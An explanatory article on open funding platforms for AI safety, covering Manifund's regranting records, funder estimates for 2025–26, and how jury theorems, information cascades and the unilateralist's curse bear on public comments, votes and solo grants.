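# Public comments, votes and regranting on open funding platforms for AI safety

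## How open grant platforms work

An open grant platform is a website where people publish requests for project funding and anybody can comment on, endorse, vote on or help fund them. Conventional foundations do most of this in private. Applicants write to the staff, the staff consult people they trust, and outsiders eventually see a list of the successful applications. Since 2023, a handful of open platforms have appeared in AI safety, the field of research, policy work and public communication aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. One is Manifund, a US charity that Austin Chen founded in 2023. Manifund reports an all-time total of $18 million in funding for 520 projects.

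The argument for openness is that people outside a foundation know things its staff do not, and a public page lets them share that knowledge. This may not work, because people may copy opinions they can see, some will have friends among the applicants, and a crowd may be worse than a specialist at judging research.

### From proposal to report

Michaël Trazzi had directed a documentary about a Californian AI bill and begun posting short clips about AI risk online. In August 2025, he asked Manifund's users for $40,000 to continue for 20 weeks (Trazzi, 2025, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions of people*). At $2,000 a week, a smaller total would fund proportionally fewer weeks.

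Anyone can post such a proposal. Manifund asks the applicant for a description, a sum, a deadline and a signature on a grant agreement. Donors' offers are only pledges until they add up to a minimum that the applicant has set. For instance, Singh (2025) proposed in *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* to pay small online creators to make videos about AI safety research, with a minimum of $10,000 and a goal of $55,000. Before Singh could receive any money, he had to sign the agreement, pledges had to reach the minimum by 10 December 2025, and Manifund had to approve the project. Otherwise donors would get their money back, so nobody risked paying for part of a project that would only work if done in full. Six days before the deadline, Singh had no pledges and no comments.

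Trazzi did find one in Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who asked what messages the clips would carry, got a long answer, and paid for another month of work. Nanda was not confident that the project was a good idea but thought it worth finding out. Marcus Abramovitch posted the most detailed criticism on the page and explained why he would not fund the project. Abramovitch is one of Manifund's regrantors, who receive a budget from a donor and can usually make grants on their own. He doubted that posting one to three clips a day was a full-time job, and thought that students or people in cheaper countries could deliver four or five times the impact for the money. He said he had come across the proposal because it was high on the site and people he respected had donated. Jesse Richardson, who was undecided, wanted to see whether Trazzi's reply had satisfied Abramovitch. It had not, but Richardson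 gave a small sum anyway.

Before paying a grant, Manifund's staff check mainly whether a US charity may lawfully fund the work, which rules out donations to political campaigns. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason, though its policy is to defer strongly to regrantors. The legal check can delay funding. When Holly Elmore sought money to organise people for a moratorium on frontier AI, Manifund had to work out how much of the work a charity could fund, and in the meantime Elmore opened a separate GoFundMe page for individual donors.

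Then the grantee reports back. Trazzi posted results under the proposal every two weeks: 2.6 million views in the first fortnight, 2.4 million in the second, and 18,000 TikTok followers against a target of 15,000. On grantmaking.ai, a newer platform that distributes its grants through Manifund, reporting is a condition of the money. Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, asked grantees for brief public updates every quarter. ("X-risk" is existential risk: the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.)

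### What binds a funder and what only informs

Comments and endorsements inform whoever holds the money, but that person may ignore them. An endorsement is a public statement by a named person that a project deserves funding, and the endorser risks some reputation by making it. In grantmaking.ai's first round, three named reviewers judged the applications, and comments and endorsements from everyone else were meant to help them.

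Votes are advice if the funder can still decide as it likes, but they are binding if a formula turns them into money. *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (2024) describes a round with binding votes for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has. Manifund gave members of the community small sums to direct to any project in the round, including $100 for having had an account before August 2024. It then matched their choices from a $100,000 pool by quadratic funding, a rule that gives more weight to the number of donors to a project than to the size of their gifts.

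A pledge to donate becomes binding once its conditions are met. A donation also shows others that the donor supports the project. Chen, for example, made a small donation to Trazzi expressly to signal support, and added that having also funded the documentary might have biased him.

On some platforms, comments can lead to a regranting budget, and recommendations can lead to funding commitments. Brooks set aside $100,000 of grantmaking.ai's first $1 million as regranting budgets for the top commenters, so someone could get money to give away just by writing good comments. On Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, evaluators with strong track records recommend grants. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, promised funders access to almost all the evaluations before they committed anything. The recommendations are advice until the round closes, when each funder locks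 in a budget and an order of priorities. Funders then have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars any who don't from all later rounds.

### Who pays for AI safety work in late 2026

Open platforms handle a small part of AI safety funding. The table gives estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November. Many are best guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because funders also give through one another.

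| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | 1 |
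| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so the AI share is somewhat smaller, but no other funder gives nearly as much. Its grants are also far larger than those on an open platform. In 2025, Coefficient made 232 grants averaging nearly $1.8 million, while Manifund funded 144 projects at an average of about $41,000.

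The newest money comes from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Company employees may eventually matter more. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, expects that a few thousand people will be able to sell their shares once Anthropic goes public, and that a meaningful fraction of them will want to give to AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list. That figure covers giving to all causes, not just AI safety.

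Few people can judge where such sums should go. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that the field has 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers worldwide, a quick estimate which he calls low-confidence. In two and a half years at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals rejected or left in the queue too long because nobody had time to look at them properly. Smaller grant programmes have this problem too. The blog Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 grant applications in 2025, and acknowledged in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that some good ideas lost out because the evaluators could not examine them in enough depth.

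A shortage of evaluators hurts small projects most. An evaluator has to decide whether a project is worth doing, whether it could do harm, and whether the applicant can carry it out, and a $20,000 request needs much of the same work as a $2 million one. It therefore makes sense for a short-staffed foundation to look at the larger request first. Brooks (2026) gave this problem as a main reason for building the platform in *We're building grantmaking.ai*. Its first round offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Applicants would keep one public profile up to date instead of answering the same questions from each funder. Experienced reviewers would publish their picks with reasons, so a new donor with $500,000 to give could quickly find projects that several trusted people rated highly. Brooks also acknowledged that the site might turn into a popularity contest.

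Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) makes a related argument for part-time grantmakers. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. This is plausible, but it comes from a fundraising appeal, and Manifund doesn't test it there.

A shortage of evaluators may also be only part of the problem. Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (since renamed), agreed that staffing had held the team back. But when the team looked for projects it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent ones were ready to start. If the shortage is of good projects, more evaluators will not produce them, although a fast first grant to an unproven person might.

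### Why it is hard to tell whether a funding method works

The results of a grant can take years to show. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to some Stanford students' side project, a summer programme to prepare engineers for work in AI safety. According to Berger, quoted by Hazell, it had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff at first, so an early review would have found little to praise. The programme became MATS, which now trains cohorts of around 100 people and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Donors ultimately want to prevent a catastrophe, but nobody can observe a prevented catastrophe and credit it to a grant.

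Funders also rarely find out what became of the applicants they rejected. Astral Codex Ten turned down 612 people in 2025. If many of them did equally good work with money from elsewhere, the selection added little, however well the 42 winners did.

Hits-based giving is the practice of funding many uncertain projects in the expectation that a few successes will make up for the rest. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, in *Our grantmaking process*, compares itself to a venture capital firm that backs many start-ups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed. This may well be the right way to spend the money, but it makes track records very noisy. Suppose that one grant in 50 is a hit worth 100 units and every other grant is worth 1. A funder who makes 30 grants has a 55% chance of getting no hits, which would leave an average of 1 unit per grant. A single hit would raise the average to 4.3. A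 second funder who is twice as good at finding hits, with one in every 25 grants, still has about a 29% chance of getting none in 30. Most platforms' records are too short to tell these two funders apart.

Grantmakers disagree about how well they can identify the best grants in advance. According to *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, the top grants are much better than the marginal ones even when judged only on information available beforehand. Chen, however, had doubts at the application stage about two of the three projects that account for almost all of the value in *Austin's Scores*, an assessment of an earlier funding round. Chen thought one was too geeky and the other looked like a scam.

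Evaluators can't measure the real outcome, so they use substitutes. The simplest is completion, meaning whether the grantee did what the proposal promised. Trazzi met the proposal's goal for followers within a month. But Chen had mainly doubted whether short clips of existing interviews do the world any good, and a follower count can't settle that. Modest promises are also easier to keep than ambitious ones, so a funder that rewards completion will gradually fund fewer potential hits. Measures of output per dollar are slightly more informative. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?* proposes quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, though someone still has to decide how to adjust for quality. It acknowledges that it starts with videos because that data was easiest to get.

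Citations are the obvious thing to count when judging research. They have some value because they show that other researchers noticed the work, but they accumulate slowly, favour crowded topics, and are little use for judging a training programme or a policy campaign. A paper can also be cited many times without making any AI system safer.

Later funding is useful evidence that an early grant was good because someone else is risking money on the same judgement. Manifund relies heavily on this evidence. In 2023 its regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group that later merged into an organisation to which Coefficient granted $160 million, and Manifund treats this growth as if it were the return on an early investment. But funders watch each other. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* describes the problem of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for the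 others to move first. When that happens, an early grant helps bring about the later funding that is then taken as evidence of the grant's success. The later funder may also be wrong, and two funders with the same tastes will agree whether or not the project is good.

The remaining option is to ask people who know the field to rate grants after the fact. They can consider things that counts miss, such as a negative result that saved others a year. But they also know which projects became famous, which can sway their ratings, and they often evaluate their own organisation's grants. Richardson (2025), for example, sorted past grants into wins and poor fits in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a review for Manifund, which had run the programme. For its 2026 appeal, Manifund also had the AI system Claude rank its past regrants, and presented Claude's first five choices and its eighth as the top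 hits. The ranking covered only funded projects.

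## When pooled judgement is accurate and when people copy each other

Donors choose projects long before any results come in, so the case for open platforms rests largely on many people's guesses being better than one person's. In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this is true of a majority vote on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. His jury theorem assumes that every judge has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the judges' errors are independent, so one judge's mistake gives no clue about whether the others are mistaken. Under these conditions, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and with enough judges it is almost certain to be right.

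Suppose that each judge is independently right 60% of the time. Three judges will all be right 21.6% of the time, and exactly two will be right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. This rises to 75% with 11 judges and 98% with 101. A majority of 17 such judges is about as accurate as a specialist who is right 80% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 will be right 2% of the time.

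Adding people can make a group less accurate if they know less than the existing members. If a specialist is right 80% of the time and two other judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 74% of the time, because the other two sometimes outvote the specialist when the specialist is right. The judges also need to be answering the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a presidential election, where it is unclear whether voters should pick the candidate who best promotes the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences. Donors could have the same problem if some ask whether a project will be completed and others ask whether it might be a big success.

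### Errors that judges share

Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) considers a jury whose shared evidence may be misleading. For example, the wind might have blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret the evidence correctly, but it can't make up for misleading evidence. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches but never exceeds the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

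Grant applications are often like this because most judges read the same proposal. Suppose a proposal gives the right impression of a project 70% of the time, and each judge interprets it correctly 75% of the time. A single judge is then right 60% of the time, as before: 52.5% from interpreting an accurate proposal correctly and 7.5% from misinterpreting a misleading one. But a large group is right much less often than it would be if its members had investigated the project separately.

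| Number of judges | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, same proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

When the proposal is misleading, a single judge still has a 25% chance of being right by accident, while a majority of 101 judges has almost none. A long list of endorsements is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if all the endorsers relied on the same page.

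Secret voting doesn't stop voters from making the same mistakes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who never speak to each other may still share evidence, concepts and methods that make them wrong about the same things. Such shared influences are probably common in AI safety, which has few full-time grantmakers. New evidence does help, so a comment from someone who has worked with the applicant is probably worth more than another careful reading of the proposal.

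### How a cascade starts

Judges can also lose their independence by herding, which means following other people's visible choices instead of their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone is rational and nobody cares about fitting in.

In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to do something, such as donate to a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each donor has a private impression that is right 60% of the time, and can see what the earlier donors did but not why.

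Ann goes first and follows her impression. If she gives, Bob can infer that her impression was favourable. If his is also favourable, he gives. If it is unfavourable, the two impressions cancel out, and he tosses a coin.

If Ann and Bob have both given and Carol's impression is unfavourable, her impression cancels out Ann's, which leaves Bob's gift. Bob may have liked the project or may have tossed a coin, but his gift is still slightly more likely if the project is good (80%) than if it is bad (70%). Carol therefore puts the chance that the project is good at 53%, and gives. She would have given whatever her impression was, so the next donor, Dan, learns nothing new from her gift. Dan and everyone after him are in the same position as Carol. This is an information cascade, in which each newcomer rationally ignores private information and copies earlier choices.

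Two refusals start a cascade against the project in the same way. If Ann and Bob make opposite choices, these cancel out and Carol decides as if she were first.

If the project is good, the chance that the first two donors start a correct cascade is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The chance that they start a wrong one is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. In the remaining 0.24 of cases they split, and the next two donors face the same odds. By the tenth donor there is less than one chance in a thousand that no cascade has begun. The final consensus is therefore right 0.48 / 0.76 of the time, or about 63%, however many people join. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, give the general formula for impressions that are right with probability *p*:

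*p*(*p* + 1) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

A thousand donors who watch each other do barely better than one donor acting alone, but a secret vote among 101 of them would be right 98% of the time. If each donor's own impression is right 80% of the time, the consensus among donors who watch each other is right 86% of the time.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them then get a private tip favouring B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, which leaves the slight initial preference for A, and everyone ends up there even though their combined tips overwhelmingly favour B.

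Each of these people chose sensibly given what they could see, but by ignoring their own tips, they withheld information from everyone after them. Banerjee found that a large group could do better if the first few people had to choose without seeing each other's choices. For example, if each donor's impression is right 60% of the time, and the first 11 donors decide blind before the platform publishes the tally, everyone else can follow a majority that is right 75% of the time.

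Cascades are also easy to break. However many people have joined, the cascade contains the private information of only about two of them. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that even a public fact slightly less informative than one person's impression can make people think for themselves again. A critic who presents new evidence after 40 donations may therefore change people's minds much more easily than if all 40 donors had decided independently.

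Donation pages differ from this model. Donors can choose how much to give, and Banerjee expected choices to reveal more when people can vary how much they invest. If someone who usually gives $5,000 gives $50, other donors can infer that they have doubts. But in the model everyone also sees each refusal, whereas most people who read a proposal and decide against it probably leave no trace. A newcomer might see three gifts without knowing that 30 other readers weren't convinced.

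### When following other people makes sense

Following someone who knows much more can be sensible. If Ann is right 80% of the time and everyone copies her, everyone is right 80% of the time, which is better than the 63% they would get from a cascade among equals. But copying does harm when the person copied knows only slightly more. If Ann is right 61% of the time and the others 60%, Bob and everyone else still do best to copy her, so the consensus is right only 61% of the time. One precaution is to let the most respected person speak last. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention in their survey that, according to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority.

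Reasons are more useful than choices alone. If donors could see all the earlier impressions as well as the gifts, the shared information would keep growing and later donors would almost always choose correctly. This is a good argument for written comments. Trazzi's long answer to Nanda, for instance, gave later readers something they could assess for themselves, though a comment that only praises the team adds little to a vote.

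A donation may also be more credible than a comment because the donor has something to lose. This applies more to people who give their own money than to regrantors, who risk some reputation and give up the chance to fund something else. A donation is new evidence only if the donor looked into the project and didn't just copy the previous donor.

Some donors wait for others for reasons unrelated to information. If a project has a funding minimum, as Singh's did, each pledge is more likely to achieve something once other people have pledged.

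Reputational copying is different from all of these. Banerjee contrasts his model with one by Scharfstein and Stein, in which people are rewarded for convincing an employer that they are right. A manager may then copy a colleague to look competent, whatever they privately believe. A grantmaker could likewise endorse a project because respected colleagues have and dissenting would be embarrassing. People in an information cascade want to be right, so new evidence can change their minds. It may have much less effect on people who mainly want to avoid standing out, and the pressure on them grows as more colleagues join in.

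### When one person can fund a project alone

Regrantors can fund a project without a consensus, which risks letting the most optimistic person decide. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each goes ahead if their own estimate of its value is positive, the action tends to be taken too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even if everyone means well and nobody's estimates are biased. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest tends to be too high, and the error tends to grow with the size of the group.

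If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 13 regrantors and a 5% chance of error each, the chance that at least one funds it is about 49%.

A second signature would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would also stop many good projects that few people appreciate. The table compares the harmful project with an unusual but good one that each regrantor has a 10% chance of recognising as good. It assumes that all 13 regrantors look at both projects and judge independently.

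| Approval needed | Harmful project gets funded | Unusual good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 13 | 49% | 75% |
| Any 2 of 13 | 14% | 38% |
| A majority | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

In practice, regrantors share many beliefs and so tend to make the same mistakes. If each regrantor's error rate stays the same, this overlap makes it less likely that at least one will back a harmful project, so 49% is probably too high.

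Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing information, taking a vote, and being more cautious when others could also act. Someone about to fund a project alone should consider why nobody else has. In one of their examples, the true values of projects average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, as do the errors in people's estimates. A single decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold should rise to 0.54 when two people can each act alone, and to 1 when four can. Few regrantors will do this calculation, but public comments can help them by showing why other people turned the project down.

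Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite problem. If any one of 13 reviewers can block a project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good one, the group will reject 49% of good projects.

There is still a strong case for letting people act alone. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have opposed them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post written in reply, argues that loyalty, conformity and the punishment of dissenters already hold back too many initiatives, and that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the drawbacks. One commenter proposed a compromise in which people think independently but act together.

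Whether a grant should need a second approval depends on how much damage a failure could do. If a documentary or a training course fails, the donor usually loses little besides the money, and hits-based giving needs people who will back what others overlook. But if a project could spread dangerous technical knowledge or turn legislators against AI safety, a second approval is probably worth requiring, even though some good projects would go unfunded.

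### How to tell copying from shared information

Several people backing the same project does not by itself show that they copied each other. The Manifund regrantors who funded Timaeus may have followed each other, or each may have seen the same promise in it. Donors also tend to consider whatever a site shows them, as Abramovitch did with Trazzi's proposal.

In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for three signs of a cascade: choices that have little to do with quality, sudden reversals, and people ignoring what they privately know. On a funding platform, the first sign should show up when separate groups judge the same projects. If people copy, a few chance decisions at the start determine the outcome, so the groups should often disagree. If each person's private impression is right 60% of the time, two isolated cascades would reach opposite conclusions 47% of the time,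 whereas two secret votes, each by 101 independent judges, would do so only 4% of the time. This test can detect copying but not shared error, because two groups misled by the same proposal would agree.

An experimenter could also give an early donation to some projects at random. A random gift contains no information about quality, so if those projects attract more support than the rest, the gift must have caused it. The site would have to display all the projects equally prominently, or the gift might only have drawn attention to them. The experimenter would also have to account for funding minimums, since a gift that brings a project closer to its minimum makes the next pledge more useful.

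Collecting scores privately first is another way to check whether reviewers are copying each other. If they agree before they see each other's scores, they can't have copied them, though they may have relied on the same information or made the same mistake. If they move their scores closer together after seeing what the others gave, without learning new facts, they are probably deferring to each other.

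If donors judge independently, projects with 30 backers should succeed more often than projects with five. In a cascade, the later 25 backers would add no information, so their support shouldn't help predict success.

Anonymity can help to distinguish an information cascade from reputational copying. When nobody can see their own choices, donors who copy because they think others know more should keep copying, while those who copy to protect their reputations should copy less.

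## Regranting with public comments: the records of Manifund and grantmaking.ai

Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. Each regrantor decides alone, and Manifund publishes each grant's amount, month and regrantor, and often the regrantor's reasons. This lets regrantors see what the others are funding, and anyone can search the records for signs that regrantors copy each other.

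### How Manifund's programme works

Manifund took the idea of regranting from the FTX Future Fund, a now-defunct foundation whose own programme gave away about $100 million in six months. Manifund started with about $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor, and gave 14 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $50,000 and $400,000. A regrantor picks a project, usually after talking to the applicant, and writes up the reasons. No committee votes on the grant, but Manifund's staff check that it is legal and fits the charity's mission before they pay.

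Manifund regards the choice of regrantors as its most important decision. For 2025, regrantors had budgets of at least $100,000. Manifund (2025) looked for people who had a record of spotting talent early, could spare about five hours a month, and had contacts that other funders lacked. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers, who could already direct money elsewhere. It encouraged regrantors to make quick grants within their own networks, and to let larger funders support organisations that had already raised $1 million.

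Manifund's (2026) wish list of regrantors for the next round includes AI company employees, investors and several founders the programme has funded. Manifund wants to give more money to regrantors whose past grants turned out well, so the plan depends heavily on how it judges those grants. If it can raise $5 million, it would like to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each (Manifund, 2026).

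In 2026, Manifund also began inviting people to become regrantors with at least $50,000 of their own money. The main attraction is that many donors keep their money in donor-advised funds, which usually pay only registered charities, and Manifund can legally pass it on to independent researchers or new groups. Leo Gao piloted the idea with ten grants of $10,000, and asked for unusual, ambitious proposals that other funders might hesitate to fund. Self-funded regrantors risk their own money, so their support is probably slightly better evidence that a project is worth funding than a grant from somebody else's budget.

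According to Manifund's public dashboard *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had given $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects by June 2026. The average grant was about $15,400. The dashboard also lists the 146 grants, worth about $2 million, that regrantors made in the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026. Half of these were for less than $7,000.

A few people did much of the giving. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, and Austin Chen made 68 of the 146 grants, most of them small. Joel Becker, who worked at the AI evaluation group METR when he got his budget, and Neel Nanda together directed about 40% of the money. Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 made no grants in that cycle.

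### Timaeus

Manifund's most celebrated grant went to Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues. In mid-2023, they asked for six months of funding to test developmental interpretability, the idea that researchers can understand a neural network by studying how its internal structure forms during training. They wrote in their Manifund proposal that they had applied to two other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but had no money yet.

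Their main funder was Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he knew things about the applicant that no proposal could convey. Kidd, Marcus Abramovitch and Manifund employee Rachel Weinberg also contributed, bringing the total to $143,200. Manifund reports that Weinberg and Kidd added money because of Hubinger's funding and endorsement.

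This is the clearest case of following in Manifund's records, and it was probably sensible. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, treats Hubinger's grant as an ideal use of the programme, because donors may know that Hubinger is an expert but not which projects he privately thinks are promising. But the four names on the page were weaker evidence than four independent judgements would have been.

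The team launched Timaeus in October 2023, with Hubinger as an adviser, and SFF gave it $455,000 later that autumn. The next request on Manifund did much worse. In 2024, Hoogland's team raised only $80,680 of the $670,000 it sought for *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a proposal for four research projects. If donors had simply followed the earlier funders, the proposal should have raised more. They may have thought that larger foundations should now fund an organisation of that size.

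Hoogland closed the project in August 2026 and reported the results. Timaeus had not built the proposed detector for hidden "backdoor" behaviour in AI models, though somebody else had completed a similar project. It had not published the planned work on evaluating models. It had produced a position paper on a third topic, which it is still researching, and had never started the fourth project. Hoogland blamed the missing funding and changes in research priorities.

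By then Timaeus had found support elsewhere. Coefficient gave it two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026, Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient, which Berger called the funder's biggest for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

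### Did one grant repay the whole programme?

Manifund argues that the Timaeus grant alone would more than pay back its whole regranting budget, which it put at $5.2 million. The argument treats Timaeus as a start-up and the grants to it as investments. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. If it deserves credit for 20% of Resolution, its share of the $160 million is $32 million, or 53 times what it raised that year. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million.

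This result is fragile. Only $108 million of the grant is firm, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The 20% is also a guess. A higher figure would be defensible because four of the seven founders Resolution lists came from Timaeus, but so would a lower one, because Coefficient presents its grant as a bet on a new organisation led by Irving, who had never worked at Timaeus.

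Manifund also leaves out dilution. When a start-up sells new shares, its early investors own a smaller share of it. Timaeus or its successor raised money in each of the next three years. If each year's funders had received 20% of the organisation, those three rounds would have cut the 2023 funders' share roughly in half.

| Change to Manifund's assumptions | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| None | $7.6M |
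| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | $19.1M |
| Count only the firm $108 million | $5.15M |
| Each year's funders receive 20% of the organisation | $3.9M |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | $3.8M |

The last three values are below $5.2 million. With Manifund's other assumptions unchanged, the programme breaks even if Timaeus gets about 14% of the credit.

I would give the whole calculation little weight in any case, because a grant is not a return on investment.

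Investors who pay $32 million for part of a company expect to get more than that back. Coefficient's $160 million pays for research that Resolution has yet to do. The grant shows that Coefficient thinks highly of the team and reflects how much Coefficient now has to spend. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder made most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million in 2026. The same team might have received far less two years earlier.

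The calculation also credits the regrantors with everything that followed their grant. Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have got its SFF money anyway, but Hoogland was "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role in winning it. If Hoogland is right, the regrantors deserve more credit for what followed, but SFF's grant is weaker evidence that they judged the project well, because their endorsement helped bring it about.

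The case also can't show that regrantors choose better than other funders. The calculation treats all the money Timaeus raised in 2023 as a single round, so SFF's $455,000 earned the same 53-fold return and would now be worth $24 million. Manifund is entitled to count one success as making up for many failures, since hits-based giving works that way. But it picked this success three years later from about 200 projects, so a fair test would compare it with the best grant of another funder that had spent a similar sum.

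The evidence for a smaller benefit is good. Hoogland says the regrantors provided the team's first research funding and that the team started months earlier as a result.

### Other successes and poor fits

Some of Manifund's other favourite grants are more convincing than the one to Timaeus because it is easier to see what would have happened without them. In October 2023, Becker learned that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask AI companies to support his research. Becker gave him $7,200, which let him spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. He might have founded it anyway, but the grant was small and nobody else was offering one.

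ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, had two part-time staff and a budget of $35,000 a year when Becker and Hubinger gave it about $37,000, its first outside funding. By 2025, it had grown from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers, and Richardson was impressed that it had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media did. Regrantors also gave $335,000 in 2023 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but Manifund concedes that this was less exciting because Apollo had already raised $2 million.

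Public proposals can also attract funders from outside the platform. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the consultancy Arb Research, asked for at least $8,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000. An Open Philanthropy staff member then saw the proposal in a forum post, and the foundation added $5,000. Manifund wrote in its 2026 pitch to self-funded regrantors that Open Philanthropy funded "the rest", but according to Richardson's figures, other donors gave $12,000. Nanda was later less sure than Richardson that the grant was particularly good.

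Richardson also described three grants that seemed a poor fit for the programme:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group, for a new test of AI capabilities. The details were confidential, Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson feared that the test might help companies to build more powerful models.
- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. Richardson thought that donors who wanted to support Hendrycks's own work could do so directly. Hendrycks objected to the project's inclusion in the review, partly because it had launched only two weeks earlier.
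- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy organisation. Richardson worried that it was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Gleave stood by the grant, and pointed out that SaferAI was one of very few such groups in the EU to have gained any traction.

These grants add up to $550,000, more than a tenth of everything regrantors have given. But Richardson thought all three organisations did good work, and Chen added that some of them deserved much more money. The complaint was that regranting had added little, since the grantees were already well known. The list therefore doesn't show how often regrantors back projects that fail. Hoogland's account of the 2024 projects, which got about 12% of the money they needed, is more useful for that. A collection of such reports from ordinary grantees would be better evidence than either the favourites or the poor fits.

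### When several regrantors fund the same project

Chen wrote in 2025 that projects rarely had support from more than one regrantor. In the cycle that began that April, 63 of the 88 projects had only one, but the other 25 received about 64% of the money. Chen was one of only two regrantors for nine of those 25, and he often adds a small sum to projects he likes. Without those nine, projects with more than one regrantor still received about half of the money.

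The table shows some of the larger clusters.

| Project | Regrantors | Total | Largest share | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (AI strategy research) | 5 | $365,000 | $200,000 | February 2026 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure (forums and an event venue) | 4 | $135,000 | $50,000 | June 2025 to January 2026 |
| Apart Research (research training) | 4 | $115,000 | $100,000 | June 2025 |
| AI Digest (explainers and demonstrations) | 4 | $97,000 | $72,000 | June to December 2025 |
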